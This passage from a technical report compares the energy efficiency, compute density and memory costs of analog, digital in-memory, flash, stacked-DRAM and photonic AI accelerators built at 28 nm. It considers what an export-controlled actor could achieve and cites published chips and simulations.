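Sun and colleagues checked the model against seven fabricated chips, three analog and four digital, at 22 and 28 nm. It predicted energy to within 10 percent, and delay and area to within 20 percent. The main discrepancies had identifiable causes, such as an extra encoding circuit that slowed one digital design and the area used to smooth the power supply in one analog design.

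The energy check is weaker than its 10 percent error suggests. The researchers assumed that half the operands were zero, but three of the seven chips, one analog and two digital, have no reported sparsity. For those three, a wrong assumption could hide an error in the model. The check also leaves out the chips with high-power analog-to-digital converters (ADCs). The earlier model matched most analog chips to within 15 percent, and its largest errors included those for chips with high-power ADCs and chips with a lot of extra digital logic.

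Measured figures for complete macros avoid the problem of modelling the converters. Several designers have reported efficiency directly for 8-bit operands.

| Fabricated macro | Kind | Node | TOPS/W at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-domain SRAM macro (ISSCC 2022) | Analog | 28 nm | 37.01 |
| Delta-sigma macro (ISSCC 2023) | Analog | 22 nm | 21.38 |
| Reconfigurable processor's arrays (ISSCC 2022) | Digital | 28 nm | 36.5 |
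| Macro without ADCs (ISSCC 2022) | Digital | 28 nm | 27.38 |

National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan reports that its fabricated 28 nm time-domain macro, with 1 megabit of memory, reached an efficiency of about 39. The macro represents a sum as a delay between two signals and measures the delay. Differences in voltage and sparsity could easily explain the small gaps between the chips' efficiency figures. The figures show no clear energy advantage for analog arithmetic at 8 bits, although all of the chips are a few years old.

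Houshmand and colleagues compared published chips from several nodes and found that a newer node barely improves the energy efficiency of analog arrays but greatly improves that of digital ones. Analog should therefore be most competitive at older nodes. This is the best general argument for analog for an actor confined to 28 nm, but the 8-bit analog and digital macros are still roughly level.

### Compute density

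An analog array replaces the adder tree with analog-to-digital converters (ADCs), which take up area and add delay. In the KU Leuven arrangement, each bitline has its own ADC, so every column of 8-bit weights needs eight. The usual type of ADC resolves one bit at a time, and a longer bitline takes longer to reach a steady voltage. Adding rows spreads the ADCs' area over more MACs but makes every cycle slower.

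Sun and colleagues report a compute density of about 11 TOPS/mm² for digital arrays of any size and 5 to 10 TOPS/mm² for analog arrays. Larger analog arrays are less dense because conversion takes longer, but they also save energy, so an analog designer has to choose between energy and density. A digital designer can pick the array size to suit the network.

The absolute densities look too high, apparently because they count each clock cycle as a complete operation. An 8-bit input needs eight cycles in the digital array but would need only four in an analog array that takes two bits at a time, so fully correcting the densities could narrow or even reverse digital's lead.

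Measurements from a fabricated chip favour digital more clearly. In *Fully Row/Column-Parallel In-Memory Computing SRAM Macro* (2021), Lee, Valavi and colleagues reported 12 TOPS/mm² for a 28 nm analog macro with 1,152 rows and 256 columns. That figure counts one-bit operations, and an 8-bit multiplication contains 64 of them, so the equivalent at 8 bits is

12 ÷ 64 = 0.19 TOPS/mm²

The multiplying array of Google's first TPU reaches at least 1.1 TOPS/mm². The comparison is inexact because the analog macro includes the memory cells that hold its weights, while the TPU keeps most of its data outside the array. But even the complete TPU, with its memory and interfaces, reaches 0.28 TOPS/mm².

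Chips made at 28 nm already trail a leading-edge GPU most in density. A large analog array would need even more silicon per unit of speed, and the number of wafers a factory can process limits how much silicon an actor has.

### Small networks and large models

Peak figures assume that every row and column is in use. Sun and colleagues therefore also ran their model on the four networks of MLPerf Tiny, a set of benchmarks for devices such as sensors and microcontrollers. On whole networks, large analog arrays lost most of their energy advantage over digital arrays, and the digital arrays ran faster.

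For example, one layer of an image-recognition network has 16 input channels, 16 output channels and filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so each output adds up 16 × 3 × 3 = 144 products. In a 1,024-by-1,024 array, this layer occupies 144 rows and 16 columns of weights, or 0.2 percent of the total. Each conversion then covers 144 rows rather than 1,024, but the full bitline still has to charge. With the component values above, the analog energy rises from 38 femtojoules per MAC to about 230, even with all the unused columns switched off. A digital array would use about 267, so the analog advantage shrinks from sevenfold to about 15 percent.

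Depthwise layers, common in networks for phones, fill the array even less. They apply a separate 3-by-3 filter to each channel, so each sum has only nine products. In a 1,024-row array, the converters alone would use 2 picojoules per MAC, more than seven times the total for a digital array.

Smaller arrays fit such layers better, but they require more data movement. Houshmand and colleagues modelled four 4-bit designs at 0.8 volts, ranging from a single array of 1,152 by 256 to 192 arrays of 48 by 4. Large analog arrays did best on ResNet8, a network with ordinary convolutions. Designs with many small arrays were more efficient on DS-CNN and MobileNetV1, which rely on depthwise layers and on filters one pixel wide. But each small array adds up fewer products, so these designs fetched inputs and stored partial sums more often, which offset some of the saving.

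The fourth network, an autoencoder, consists entirely of fully connected layers. These fill a large array well, but they use each weight only once per input, so the array spends much of its energy rewriting weights. Analog arithmetic does not reduce that energy. By contrast, the layer with 144 products per output applies the same weights at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions in the image.

These benchmarks understate how well a large model would fill an analog array. The matrices in a language model usually have thousands of rows and columns, so even a 1,024-row array would seldom be partly empty. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, states that analog hardware needs sufficiently large matrix multiplications to stay busy. A poor result on MobileNetV1 is therefore weak evidence about how an analog chip would perform on language models.

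The benchmarks also fail to test the main difficulty of large models, which is that a language model does not fit into the chip's arrays and stay there as a tiny network may. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a chip has to keep streaming weights in from outside. They expect analog arithmetic to help most while a model processes its prompt, because each weight is then used for many tokens at once. The saving is smaller while the model generates its answer one token at a time, unless the chip serves many users together or checks several drafted tokens in one pass. Attention is another problem because it multiplies two sets of numbers that both depend on the input, so an in-memory array would have to store one of them afresh for each new text.

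### The claim of a 25-fold advantage

The strongest published case for analog at 28 nm comes from Chen and colleagues, who work at Princeton University and EnCharge AI, a company developing analog in-memory chips. In September 2026 they put the efficiency of an analog SRAM macro from 2024 at 127.5 TOPS/W for 8-bit operands, 24.9 times that of digital arithmetic. Both figures are for 28 nm-class processes at 0.8 volts:

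8,161 ÷ 64 = 127.5 TOPS/W
2 operations ÷ 0.390 picojoules = 5.13 TOPS/W

The macro adds charges on metal capacitors, which manufacturers can match closely, so random variation causes less error than in most analog designs. The figure of 8,161 counts one-bit operations. Lee and colleagues used the same count in 2021 when they reported 5,796 TOPS/W for a predecessor, and that would be about 91 TOPS/W at 8 bits.

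Dividing by 64 is a reasonable first step if the macro processes operands in slices and combines the results afterwards, because four 4-bit multiplications make up one 8-bit multiplication. But the division leaves out the energy of combining them, and the converters' resolution is unchanged, so the resulting figure is for 8-bit operands whose sums are far less accurate than in ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. Houshmand and colleagues rejected one-bit figures for their comparison because they thought these gave a distorted picture of the designs. Still, the claimed total of about 16 femtojoules is at least plausible, given the estimate of 7.4 femtojoules per MAC for four 9-bit conversions.

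The digital side of the comparison is weaker. *Dual-Mode Logic 8 × 8 Bit Multiplier Accumulator* (Taco and Lanuzza, 2019) describes a single test circuit built to demonstrate an unusual style of logic. The circuit is one multiplier with its own accumulator, not an in-memory array. Its efficiency also depends strongly on voltage. It used 88 femtojoules per MAC (22.7 TOPS/W) at 0.4 volts and 40 MHz, and 610 femtojoules (3.3 TOPS/W) at 0.9 volts and 1 GHz.

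Other digital baselines at 28 nm give much smaller ratios.

| Digital baseline | TOPS/W | Analog advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Single multiplier at 0.8 V | 5.13 | 24.9 times |
| Modelled in-memory array at 0.8 V, every gate switching | 9.5 | 13 times |
| Fabricated in-memory arrays (ISSCC 2022) | 36.5 | 3.5 times |
| Fabricated in-memory macro (ISSCC 2026) | 106.85 | 1.2 times |

The ratio of 3.5 is the best supported because it compares two fabricated designs, and the digital one has a known operand width and sparsity. The last ratio is less certain because the newest macro's voltage and sparsity are unknown. If the analog macro keeps its efficiency on data with few zeros, its advantage there could be nearer 13 than 3.5. An advantage of three or four times over a digital array is therefore quite possible if the network tolerates the rounding.

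Even a 25-fold cut in arithmetic energy, to 16 femtojoules per MAC, would raise the first TPU's efficiency only from 2.3 TOPS/W to about 4, because arithmetic takes under half of the chip's energy. Chen and colleagues answer that a better-organised chip moves less data, so arithmetic takes a larger share of the energy. They cite a study of transformer accelerators in which the computing array used most of the energy after careful optimisation. Keeping weights in the SRAM arrays would also cut some data movement, but a digital in-memory chip can do that too.

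### Fewer converter bits for floating-point numbers

Many language models now use floating-point formats of four to eight bits. These formats store each number as a few significant digits, called the mantissa, and an exponent that sets their scale. They suit data in which a few values are far larger than the rest. Ordinary analog arrays handle these formats badly because they first shift all the numbers onto one common scale. A value 64 times smaller than the largest then sits six binary places lower, and the converters need extra bits to register it.

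Rojkov and colleagues propose local normalization, which keeps each number at its own scale inside the array. Each cell multiplies only the mantissas, so its output stays large. The cell then passes its charge to the shared wire through a capacitor chosen according to the exponents, so products with smaller exponents contribute proportionally less. A small digital adder tree tracks the total scale, and the chip multiplies the ADC's reading by it. This method lowers the required ADC resolution by at least 1.5 bits, and by more than 6 bits for data with the rare, very large values found in language models.

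The energy results come from a model of a 32-by-32 array that uses the KU Leuven parameters for 28 nm. With a 4-bit floating-point format, local normalization cut the energy per operation by 23 percent compared with a conventional analog array. With a 6-bit format, the array with local normalization needed 29 femtojoules per operation, or 34 TOPS/W, while the conventional array could not handle the format within a practical energy limit. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels, which the researchers cite as enough for most edge applications, the array with local normalization covered four more bits of range than the conventional design for the same 30 femtojoules. Changing the assumed converter energy by 10 percent in either direction changed the 23 percent saving to 21 or 25 percent.

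The study compares analog arrays only with each other, but the shared component values allow a rough comparison with digital. A signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels is about what 6-bit integers provide. A digital 32-by-32 array with 6-bit inputs and 4-bit weights would use roughly 120 femtojoules per MAC with every gate switching. An analog MAC counts as two operations at 30 femtojoules each, so it uses 60 femtojoules, about half as much. Analog saves energy here, even though an array this size was too small for it to do so at 8 bits, because each cell handles a whole input and a whole weight at once and each conversion serves 32 MACs.

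Analog's advantage shrinks as precision rises. At 47 decibels, close to 8-bit integers, the analog array reaches the study's limit of 100 femtojoules per operation, or 200 per MAC. A digital array with 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights would use about 160 femtojoules per MAC. Sparse data would also favour digital, as it does in the larger arrays.

Local normalization also takes up area. Rojkov and colleagues simulated a cell from its layout in a 22 nm planar process but did not manufacture it. The cell covers 10.5 square micrometres, and its capacitors take up 2.6 times the area they would need without the extra stage. Conventional methods would need 16 times the capacitor area to cover the same range, so the method is compact by analog standards. But it still adds area to a type of array whose main weakness at 28 nm is already low density.

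## How much does moving weights cost, and does analog storage avoid it?

The comparisons between analog and digital arrays so far have mostly assumed that the weights are already in place. If a model does not fit on the chip, the chip has to fetch weights from DRAM, the main memory of ordinary computers, and one fetch can use a hundred times as much energy as the multiplication that follows. Reducing the energy used for arithmetic therefore saves little. Memory cells that both store a weight and multiply by it would save far more, as would moving the DRAM much closer to the processor, which is also possible with a digital chip.

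### Fetching a weight and using it

In their system model, Sun and colleagues assume that reading one bit from DRAM takes 3.7 picojoules, so an 8-bit weight costs

8 × 3.7 = 29.6 pJ

The 28 nm digital in-memory MAC estimated earlier uses 0.267 picojoules, so fetching the weight takes about 110 times as much energy as using it.

The figure of 3.7 picojoules per bit comes from university course material, but newer estimates are similar or higher. *RPU* (2026), a design for a language-model processor, cites 3.44 for HBM3e, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *SSD Offloading for LLM Mixture-of-Experts Weights Considered Harmful in Energy Efficiency* (2025) estimates 4.2 for HBM, and *LLMET* (2026) assumes 5.7 to 6.6. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough power and bandwidth figures that imply about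 3 for the newest HBM, 7 for the low-power DRAM in phones and 29 for ordinary server modules. An actor under export controls may be unable to buy HBM, and 3.7 is optimistic for a chip without it.

A chip can spread the cost of a fetch by using the weight several times before replacing it:

energy per MAC = fetch energy ÷ weight reuse + arithmetic energy

Bowen, Regev and colleagues (2023), in *Analog, In-memory Compute Architectures for Artificial Intelligence*, derive a general version of this formula. Suppose that analog or photonic hardware made the arithmetic ten times cheaper, 0.027 picojoules instead of 0.267. At a reuse of 100, the energy per MAC would fall from

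29.6 ÷ 100 + 0.267 = 0.563 pJ

to

29.6 ÷ 100 + 0.027 = 0.323 pJ

which is a saving of 43 percent. The table gives the saving at other levels of reuse.

| MACs per fetched weight | Fetching | Digital arithmetic | Total per MAC | Saved by tenfold cheaper arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6 pJ | 0.267 pJ | 29.9 pJ | 1% |
| 100 | 0.296 pJ | 0.267 pJ | 0.563 pJ | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.030 pJ | 0.267 pJ | 0.297 pJ | 81% |

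With phone-type DRAM at 7 picojoules per bit, the saving at a reuse of 100 would be only 29 percent.

### Which workloads reuse their weights

The first row of the table is a language model generating text for a single user. It produces one token at a time, and an ordinary model uses each weight once per token. Ma and Patterson describe token generation as limited by memory rather than arithmetic. When the chip serves many users together, it can apply each fetched weight to one token from every user, so a batch of 100 users gives a reuse of 100.

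Many current models get less from batching. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. One Qwen3 model has 128 experts and uses eight per token. With 64 users, an expert receives on average

64 × 8 ÷ 128 = 4 tokens

so its weights have a reuse of about 4. A reuse of 100 would take 1,600 simultaneous users.

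Batching also doesn't reduce how much of the KV cache, the model's record of each conversation, must be read per token. Attention reads this record for every new token, and users cannot share it. In the models tested in *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), each cached number is used in one to 16 MACs per token. With long conversations, much of the memory traffic therefore stays near the top of the table however many users the chip serves.

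A model processes all the tokens in a prompt at once, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens uses each weight about 1,000 times. Training processes many tokens together, so it also reuses weights heavily. In both cases, more energy-efficient arithmetic could in principle save most of the energy. But training changes the weights after every batch and needs more precision than analog hardware easily provides.

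Simulations of whole systems agree with the formula at low reuse. *Sangam* (2025) models an accelerator that places its logic right beside the DRAM. When the simulated accelerator ran a language model with 7 billion weights, computation and communication together took about 5 to 20 percent of the energy over a range of prompt lengths and batch sizes, so arithmetic that used no energy would have saved at most about a fifth.

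Analog hardware that reloads its weights has a further cost. Bowen, who works at the photonic computing company Neurophos, and colleagues include the energy of converting each weight to an analog setting. For an array with N inputs and M outputs that processes L input vectors between reloads, their energy per operation is

input DAC energy ÷ M + weight DAC energy ÷ L + ADC energy ÷ N

A bigger array reduces the first and last terms but not the middle one. When L is 1, as in generating text for one user, the array needs a full weight conversion for every use. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that this can eliminate the usual advantage of large analog arrays. The same applies to a photonic chip that must keep changing its weights.

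### Cells that keep the weights in place

Some memory cells can hold an analog weight for years without power. A flash cell is a transistor with an insulated layer. A high-voltage pulse pushes electrons into the layer, and the trapped charge changes how much current the transistor passes. In a resistive memory cell, voltage pulses grow or shrink a conducting filament inside a thin insulator. A phase-change cell contains a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy, and heat pulses switch part of it between the two states.

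In all three, the cell's conductance represents the weight, and the array adds up currents as described earlier. The weight never leaves its cell, so the fetch term in the formula disappears. This matters most for flash, because ordinary flash reads use a lot of energy. *SSD Offloading* gives a figure of 102 picojoules per bit, or about 410 picojoules for a 4-bit weight. An analog flash array measures only the combined current of the weights instead of reading each one.

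The size of flash, resistive and phase-change cells depends less on the logic node than SRAM's does. An ordinary SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so an 8-bit weight takes 48 transistors, and its area shrinks mainly when transistors do. A flash, resistive or phase-change cell can hold several bits. Its size depends largely on the storage material and on the voltage or current needed to program it, neither of which improves much with a finer logic process. Flash makers can also stack cells in dozens of layers on a separate wafer, where the logic node doesn't affect them.

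Several of these memories are available at 28 nm, mainly for microcontrollers. TSMC has developed flash and resistive memory for its 28 nm process, and STMicroelectronics makes phase-change memory at that node. Samsung began producing 28 nm magnetic memory in 2019, but a magnetic cell normally has only two states, so it suits analog weights poorly. All of these products store program code as ordinary bits. A designer who wanted 16 levels per cell would have to develop the programming method and show that the levels don't drift. SRAM is the only memory that every 28 nm logic factory can supply.

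Fixed weights also make a chip less flexible. Loading a new model into flash means erasing whole blocks and then programming the cells one by one, and each cell survives only a limited number of erasures. These limits rule out training and make flash unsuitable for the KV cache, so a language-model chip that stores its weights in flash still needs some DRAM.

### Chips that compute inside their memory

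*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026), from IBM and the American memory maker Micron, has the best recent comparison of such chips. It describes a new flash macro and compares it with earlier designs. Mythic, an American start-up, made the 40 nm flash chip in the comparison, and IBM made both phase-change chips. The last column of the table below adds the area that a model with 7 billion weights would cover at each density.

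| Chip | Logic node | TOPS/W | TOPS/mm² | Weights per mm² | Area for 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic flash chip (2022) | 40 nm | 5.2 | 0.087 | 410,000 | 17,000 mm² |
| Resistive macro (2025) | 65 nm | 20.7 | 0.014 | 3,900 | 1,800,000 mm² |
| Phase-change speech chip (2023) | 14 nm | 20 | 0.53 | 66,000 | 106,000 mm² |
| Phase-change 64-core chip (2023) | 14 nm | 9.76 | 1.55 | about 100,000 | 70,000 mm² |
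| 3D-NAND macro (2026) | 14 nm | 4.2 | 0.58 | 4.8 million | 1,500 mm² |
| Digital SRAM macro (2026) | 16 nm | 62.84 | 1.69 | 137,000 | 51,000 mm² |

The density given for the 64-core chip is its 4 million weights divided by its area of 40.7 mm². Narayanan and colleagues report 28,000 per square millimetre, which does not match that calculation. All the efficiency figures cover only the computing arrays, and the SRAM figure excludes the energy used to reload weights.

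The new macro bonds a logic die directly to a wafer of 3D NAND, the stacked flash used in solid-state drives. Each of its four arrays stacks 48 layers, which lets it store far more weights per square millimetre than the other chips. It doesn't compute any faster, because it uses only one layer at a time, or one weight in 48. A full pass through all the layers takes about 17 microseconds.

The 28 nm SRAM macro described earlier stores about 136,000 8-bit weights per square millimetre, counting a megabit as 2²⁰ bits. The 3D-NAND macro is about 35 times as dense and Mythic's chip three times. However, the 3D-NAND macro's errors are equivalent to storing weights with only 3 to 4 bits. If the SRAM also stored 4-bit weights, its density would double, making 3D NAND about 18 times as dense and Mythic's chip 1.5 times. The two phase-change chips are less dense than the SRAM even when it stores 8-bit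 weights.

Cell size explains little of these differences because the surrounding electronics take up so much room. Memory fills about half of Mythic's 190 mm² and a similar share of the phase-change speech chip. In the 3D-NAND macro it covers only about 0.25 of the 5 mm², with converters, input drivers and control circuits filling the rest. Those circuits do depend on the logic node. Of the analog chips in the table, only Mythic's and the resistive macro use logic that a 28 nm factory could make.

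A 28 nm version of the 3D-NAND macro would need more area for its electronics. Even at three times the area, it would store 1.6 million weights per square millimetre, about six times as many as SRAM with 4-bit weights. Narayanan and colleagues also expect to shrink the circuits considerably by removing features that only a test chip needs. An actor limited to 28 nm would find it harder to secure a supply of 3D NAND wafers and a process for bonding them to logic than to accommodate the extra area.

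### When avoiding the fetch pays off

Neither flash chip is especially efficient at arithmetic. Mythic's 5.2 TOPS/W equals 0.38 picojoules per MAC, and the 3D-NAND macro's 4.2 TOPS/W equals 0.48. A 28 nm digital array with 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights would use about 0.16, by the component estimate in the previous section. Flash's entire benefit comes from avoiding the weight fetch. If a digital chip uses each fetched weight only once, fetching a 4-bit weight adds 14.8 picojoules to each MAC, which makes the chip 30 to 40 times less efficient than the flash chips.

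As reuse rises, the digital chip catches up. It draws level when its fetch energy, divided by the reuse, equals the extra energy of the analog MAC:

14.8 ÷ (0.385 − 0.160) = about 66 MACs per weight for Mythic
14.8 ÷ (0.476 − 0.160) = about 47 for the 3D-NAND macro

A dense model serving more than about 70 users at once would therefore run more efficiently on the digital chip. The estimate leaves out the energy used to move data between parts of either chip, so the true crossover could be well above or below these values. The phase-change speech chip and the resistive macro, at about 0.1 picojoules per MAC, would use less energy than the digital chip however often each weight is reused. But the phase-change chip needs 14 nm logic, and the resistive macro holds only about 65,000 weights.

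Mythic's approach also needs a lot of silicon. Its compute density of 0.087 TOPS/mm² is less than a third of the first TPU's, and a model with 7 billion weights would take about 90 of Mythic's chips. Neither problem matters much for a small network that runs constantly on one device, such as a camera, because the network fits on one chip and the device serves one user.

### DRAM bonded to older logic

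Digital designers can also reduce the energy of the fetch itself. Most of the energy of a DRAM read goes into moving the bit rather than sensing it. In *RPU*'s model, opening a row of memory cells takes only 0.18 picojoules per bit when data streams out in order. Moving a bit across the die takes 0.2 picojoules per millimetre, and each layer of an HBM stack adds about 0.15 picojoules.

Hybrid bonding shortens that route. It joins a DRAM die face to face with a logic die through copper contacts, about 110,000 per square millimetre, so each part of the processor reads the memory directly above it. Li and colleagues, from Peking University, the Chinese memory designer UniIC and other institutions, cite 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit for such memory, around 80 percent less than HBM. The 0.88 figure comes from a paper whose title refers to the logic-to-memory interface, so a full read may use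 somewhat more energy.

With these values, fetching an 8-bit weight takes 5.3 to 7.0 picojoules. The table compares the savings from bonded DRAM with the savings from arithmetic that uses a tenth of the energy, both relative to a 28 nm digital chip with ordinary DRAM.

| MACs per fetched weight | Tenfold cheaper arithmetic | Bonded DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 76–81% |
| 100 | 43% | 40–43% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 8% |

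For text generation with small batches, improving memory saves far more energy than improving arithmetic. Bonded DRAM also weakens the case for analog flash. With 4-bit weights, the digital chip would become more efficient than Mythic's at a reuse of about 12 to 16, and more efficient than the 3D-NAND macro at 8 to 11. But bonded DRAM strengthens the case for putting low-energy arithmetic beside it. At a reuse of 100, cutting the energy of arithmetic tenfold saves more than 70 percent with bonded DRAM, compared with 43 percent without it. An analog SRAM array under a layer of DRAM could combine low-energy memory access with low-energy arithmetic, if designers solved its density and precision problems.

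Li and colleagues simulated a design with a 28 nm logic die under a single DRAM die. Each chip has 16 cores of 6.76 mm², and each core has 256 megabytes of DRAM above it. The design stores about 40 million 8-bit weights per square millimetre of chip footprint, eight times the density of the 3D-NAND macro and nearly 300 times that of 28 nm SRAM. A model with 7 billion weights would fit on two chips. Each 108 mm² chip would read 410 gigabytes per second, 12 times the bandwidth of the first TPU, which had up to three times the area.

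Li and colleagues checked their simulator against a fabricated chip and found errors below 9 percent, but that chip had 7 nm logic. Physical evidence at 28 nm comes from a chip presented at ISSCC 2026, which stacks two DRAM dies on one logic die and reads 12.77 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. That is about twice the figure for Nvidia's H200, a recent 4 nm-class GPU with HBM, which reads about 6 on a die of roughly 800 mm², although the H200 has far more arithmetic per square millimetre.

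More bandwidth can make up for slower logic when reuse is low. Li and colleagues also simulated a large 7 nm chip with four layers of DRAM. It had a quarter of the H200's peak speed but more than three times its memory bandwidth. On average, it generated text 2.5 times as fast as the H200, with 6.7 times the energy efficiency. A 28 nm version would be slower and less efficient, but its gain would also come from memory bandwidth.

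Heat limits how far a designer can take this, because DRAM loses data faster when hot. Li and colleagues kept their chips below 85°C. The simulated 28 nm chips stayed under 59°C, while the 7 nm chip lost 30 percent of its possible arithmetic when its bandwidth was doubled. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a low clock speed and voltage, since text generation needs little arithmetic. This suits a 28 nm process because it is also most efficient at low voltage.

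Stacking can also use other types of memory and older logic processes. At ISSCC 2026, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) presented a digital 55 nm chip for language models with four dies of resistive memory stacked on top. The memory stores ordinary bits rather than analog weights. Together the four dies deliver 25.6 gigabytes per second, and each draws 49.54 milliwatts, so reading takes about 1 picojoule per bit.

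The four dies hold only 8 megabytes, enough for part of a small model that drafts tokens. The main model's weights still come from external DRAM, and fetching them accounts for most of the energy. For a model with 7 billion weights, Dong and colleagues report 123 millijoules per token on a four-chip system, with the DRAM interface modelled. That is about 18 picojoules per weight, dozens of times the energy of a digital MAC, even though the system checks several drafted tokens each time it fetches the weights.

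### Who can make the stacked chips?

In China, the idea has moved from a proposal to announced products within a year. In late 2025, Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, argued that 14 nm logic bonded to 18 nm DRAM could approach Nvidia's 4 nm processors (TrendForce, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* called the design hypothetical and found no evidence that anyone could build it.

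By July 2026 the Chinese company DFSX had presented a chip of this kind, the DF1000. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that it combines 14 nm logic with bonded DRAM from a domestic supply chain. DFSX gives its speed as 520 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second, about half the H200's, and its memory bandwidth as up to 6.4 terabytes per second, about a third more than the H200's. *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that company's claim about its own stacked chip for edge devices. In Taiwan, PieceMakers plans to ship stacked DRAM for AI processors in 2027, according to *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026).

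The DF1000 needs a more advanced logic process than 28 nm, so it does not directly prove what a 28 nm factory could achieve. Its memory is more relevant, because the same kind of DRAM can sit on older logic, as the ISSCC 2026 chip shows.

A logic factory can't make that DRAM, because DRAM cells store charge in deep or tall capacitors and need their own process and factory. Hybrid bonding also requires very flat, precisely aligned wafers. China has a large DRAM maker, CXMT, and a large flash maker, YMTC. Both had a record year in 2026, but no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Bonded DRAM would let China use the memory it already makes. Analog flash on the logic die, as in Mythic's chip, would be most useful to an actor with a 28 nm logic factory but no DRAM supplier, since that actor couldn't use bonded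 DRAM.

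## Could a photonic accelerator win once its electronics are counted?

A photonic chip that cannot hold a whole model has to fetch weights from the same DRAM as a digital chip, at the same energy per bit. It can therefore use less energy overall only if light saves more in the multiplication than the surrounding circuits use. Published estimates differ. Researchers at IBM and Heidelberg University put the best photonic cores at no more than 15 TOPS/W, little better than a modelled 28 nm digital array of similar precision. A study with co-authors from the photonic computing company Lightmatter found a complete photonic system almost six times as efficient as a digital one. Most of the gap comes from a few assumptions about components and from the choice of digital baseline.

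### One product through the chip

Suppose a layer multiplies 100 inputs by a 100-by-100 matrix. On the signal path described earlier, the chip reads 100 8-bit numbers from SRAM and sends them through 100 DACs and modulators. It collects the results with 100 photodetectors, amplifiers and ADCs, then writes them back to SRAM. The chip performs 10,000 MACs in one tick. If a layer has more than 100 inputs, the results are partial sums that digital adders have to combine.

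A modulator's transmission varies nonlinearly with voltage, so Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues in the IBM and Heidelberg group use only the nearly linear range, where it passes between about 20 and 80 percent of the light.

The photodetector currents are tiny, and the amplifiers that read them add noise. To match the accuracy of a digital chip with 4-bit weights, the signal has to span about 50 times that noise. The light at each detector must therefore swing by about 22 microwatts at a billion samples per second, and by 83 microwatts at ten billion. The lasers must supply this light after losses along the way, and a laser mounted on silicon turns only about 9 percent of its electrical power into light.

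### The energy of a photonic MAC

Each input conversion serves N outputs, and each output conversion collects N products. If the chip processes f vectors per second, it performs N² × f MACs per second, so

energy per MAC = (input energy + output energy) ÷ N + laser power ÷ (N² × f) + holding power per weight ÷ f

A larger matrix shrinks the conversion term but not the holding term. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume that a small heater keeps a microring at its setting with 2 milliwatts. At a billion samples per second, that costs

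2 mW ÷ 1 billion per second = 2 pJ per MAC

which is more than seven times the 0.267 picojoules of the modelled 28 nm digital array, before counting a single converter. At ten billion samples per second the heater costs only 0.2 picojoules per MAC, but the converters have to run ten times faster.

Faster converters need disproportionately more power or area. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume that an ADC uses 15 femtojoules per level at a billion samples per second and 50 at ten billion. An 8-bit converter has 256 levels, so the energy of one conversion rises from 3.8 to 12.8 picojoules, and the ADC's power from 4 to 128 milliwatts. The power of the ADCs in *Green Light* rises less steeply, from 2.55 to 30 milliwatts, but the faster one takes up about 50 times the area.

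The table applies the formula to a microring bank with the IBM and Heidelberg component values, assuming that each weight can use its full range.

| Energy per MAC | 100 × 100, 1 billion samples/s | 100 × 100, 10 billion samples/s | 40 × 40, 10 billion samples/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACs | 0.04 pJ | 0.04 pJ | 0.10 pJ |
| Amplifiers | 0.30 pJ | 0.03 pJ | 0.08 pJ |
| ADCs | 0.04 pJ | 0.13 pJ | 0.32 pJ |
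| Lasers | 0.08 pJ | 0.03 pJ | 0.05 pJ |
| Heaters | 2.00 pJ | 0.20 pJ | 0.20 pJ |
| Total | 2.46 pJ | 0.43 pJ | 0.74 pJ |
| Efficiency | 0.8 TOPS/W | 4.7 TOPS/W | 2.7 TOPS/W |

Ordinary microrings can't support the design in the middle column. Each input needs its own wavelength, and each ring has to respond to a band about ten times as wide as the signal to avoid distorting the pulses. A hundred inputs at ten billion samples per second would therefore need 10 terahertz of optical spectrum. A typical ring's response repeats about every 1 terahertz, and the band that telecom parts commonly use is 4 terahertz wide. The right-hand column shows the largest bank that fits in that band. It uses nearly three times as much energy per MAC as the digital array, and neither figure includes memory energy.

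Heaters and lasers do not depend on the electronic node, but DACs, amplifiers and ADCs do, as do the SRAM and control logic outside the formula. *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (Andrulis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fitted a model to published ADCs and found that area grows in proportion to the node's feature size. In this model, an ADC at 28 nm is twice as large as one at 14 nm, even if both use the same energy. The model's energy bounds also depend on the node.

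*Lightening-Transformer* (2023), a simulated photonic accelerator, uses a newer, 14 nm-class ADC that draws 14.8 milliwatts at ten billion samples per second, about a ninth of the IBM and Heidelberg figure. Some of that difference may come from the circuit design rather than the newer process. With this ADC, the 40-by-40 bank would need 0.46 picojoules per MAC instead of 0.74.

### Upper bounds for three kinds of core

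Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimated the performance limits of each of the main photonic circuits. Their estimates include lasers, optics, converters and amplifiers but not memory or digital logic.

| Photonic core | Largest matrix | Efficiency | Compute density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microring weight bank | 100 × 100 | up to 15 TOPS/W | up to 0.5 TOPS/mm² |
| Crossbar | 100 × 100 | up to 0.4 TOPS/W | up to 2 TOPS/mm² |
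| Mach-Zehnder mesh | 800 × 800 | up to 10 TOPS/W | up to 10 TOPS/mm² |

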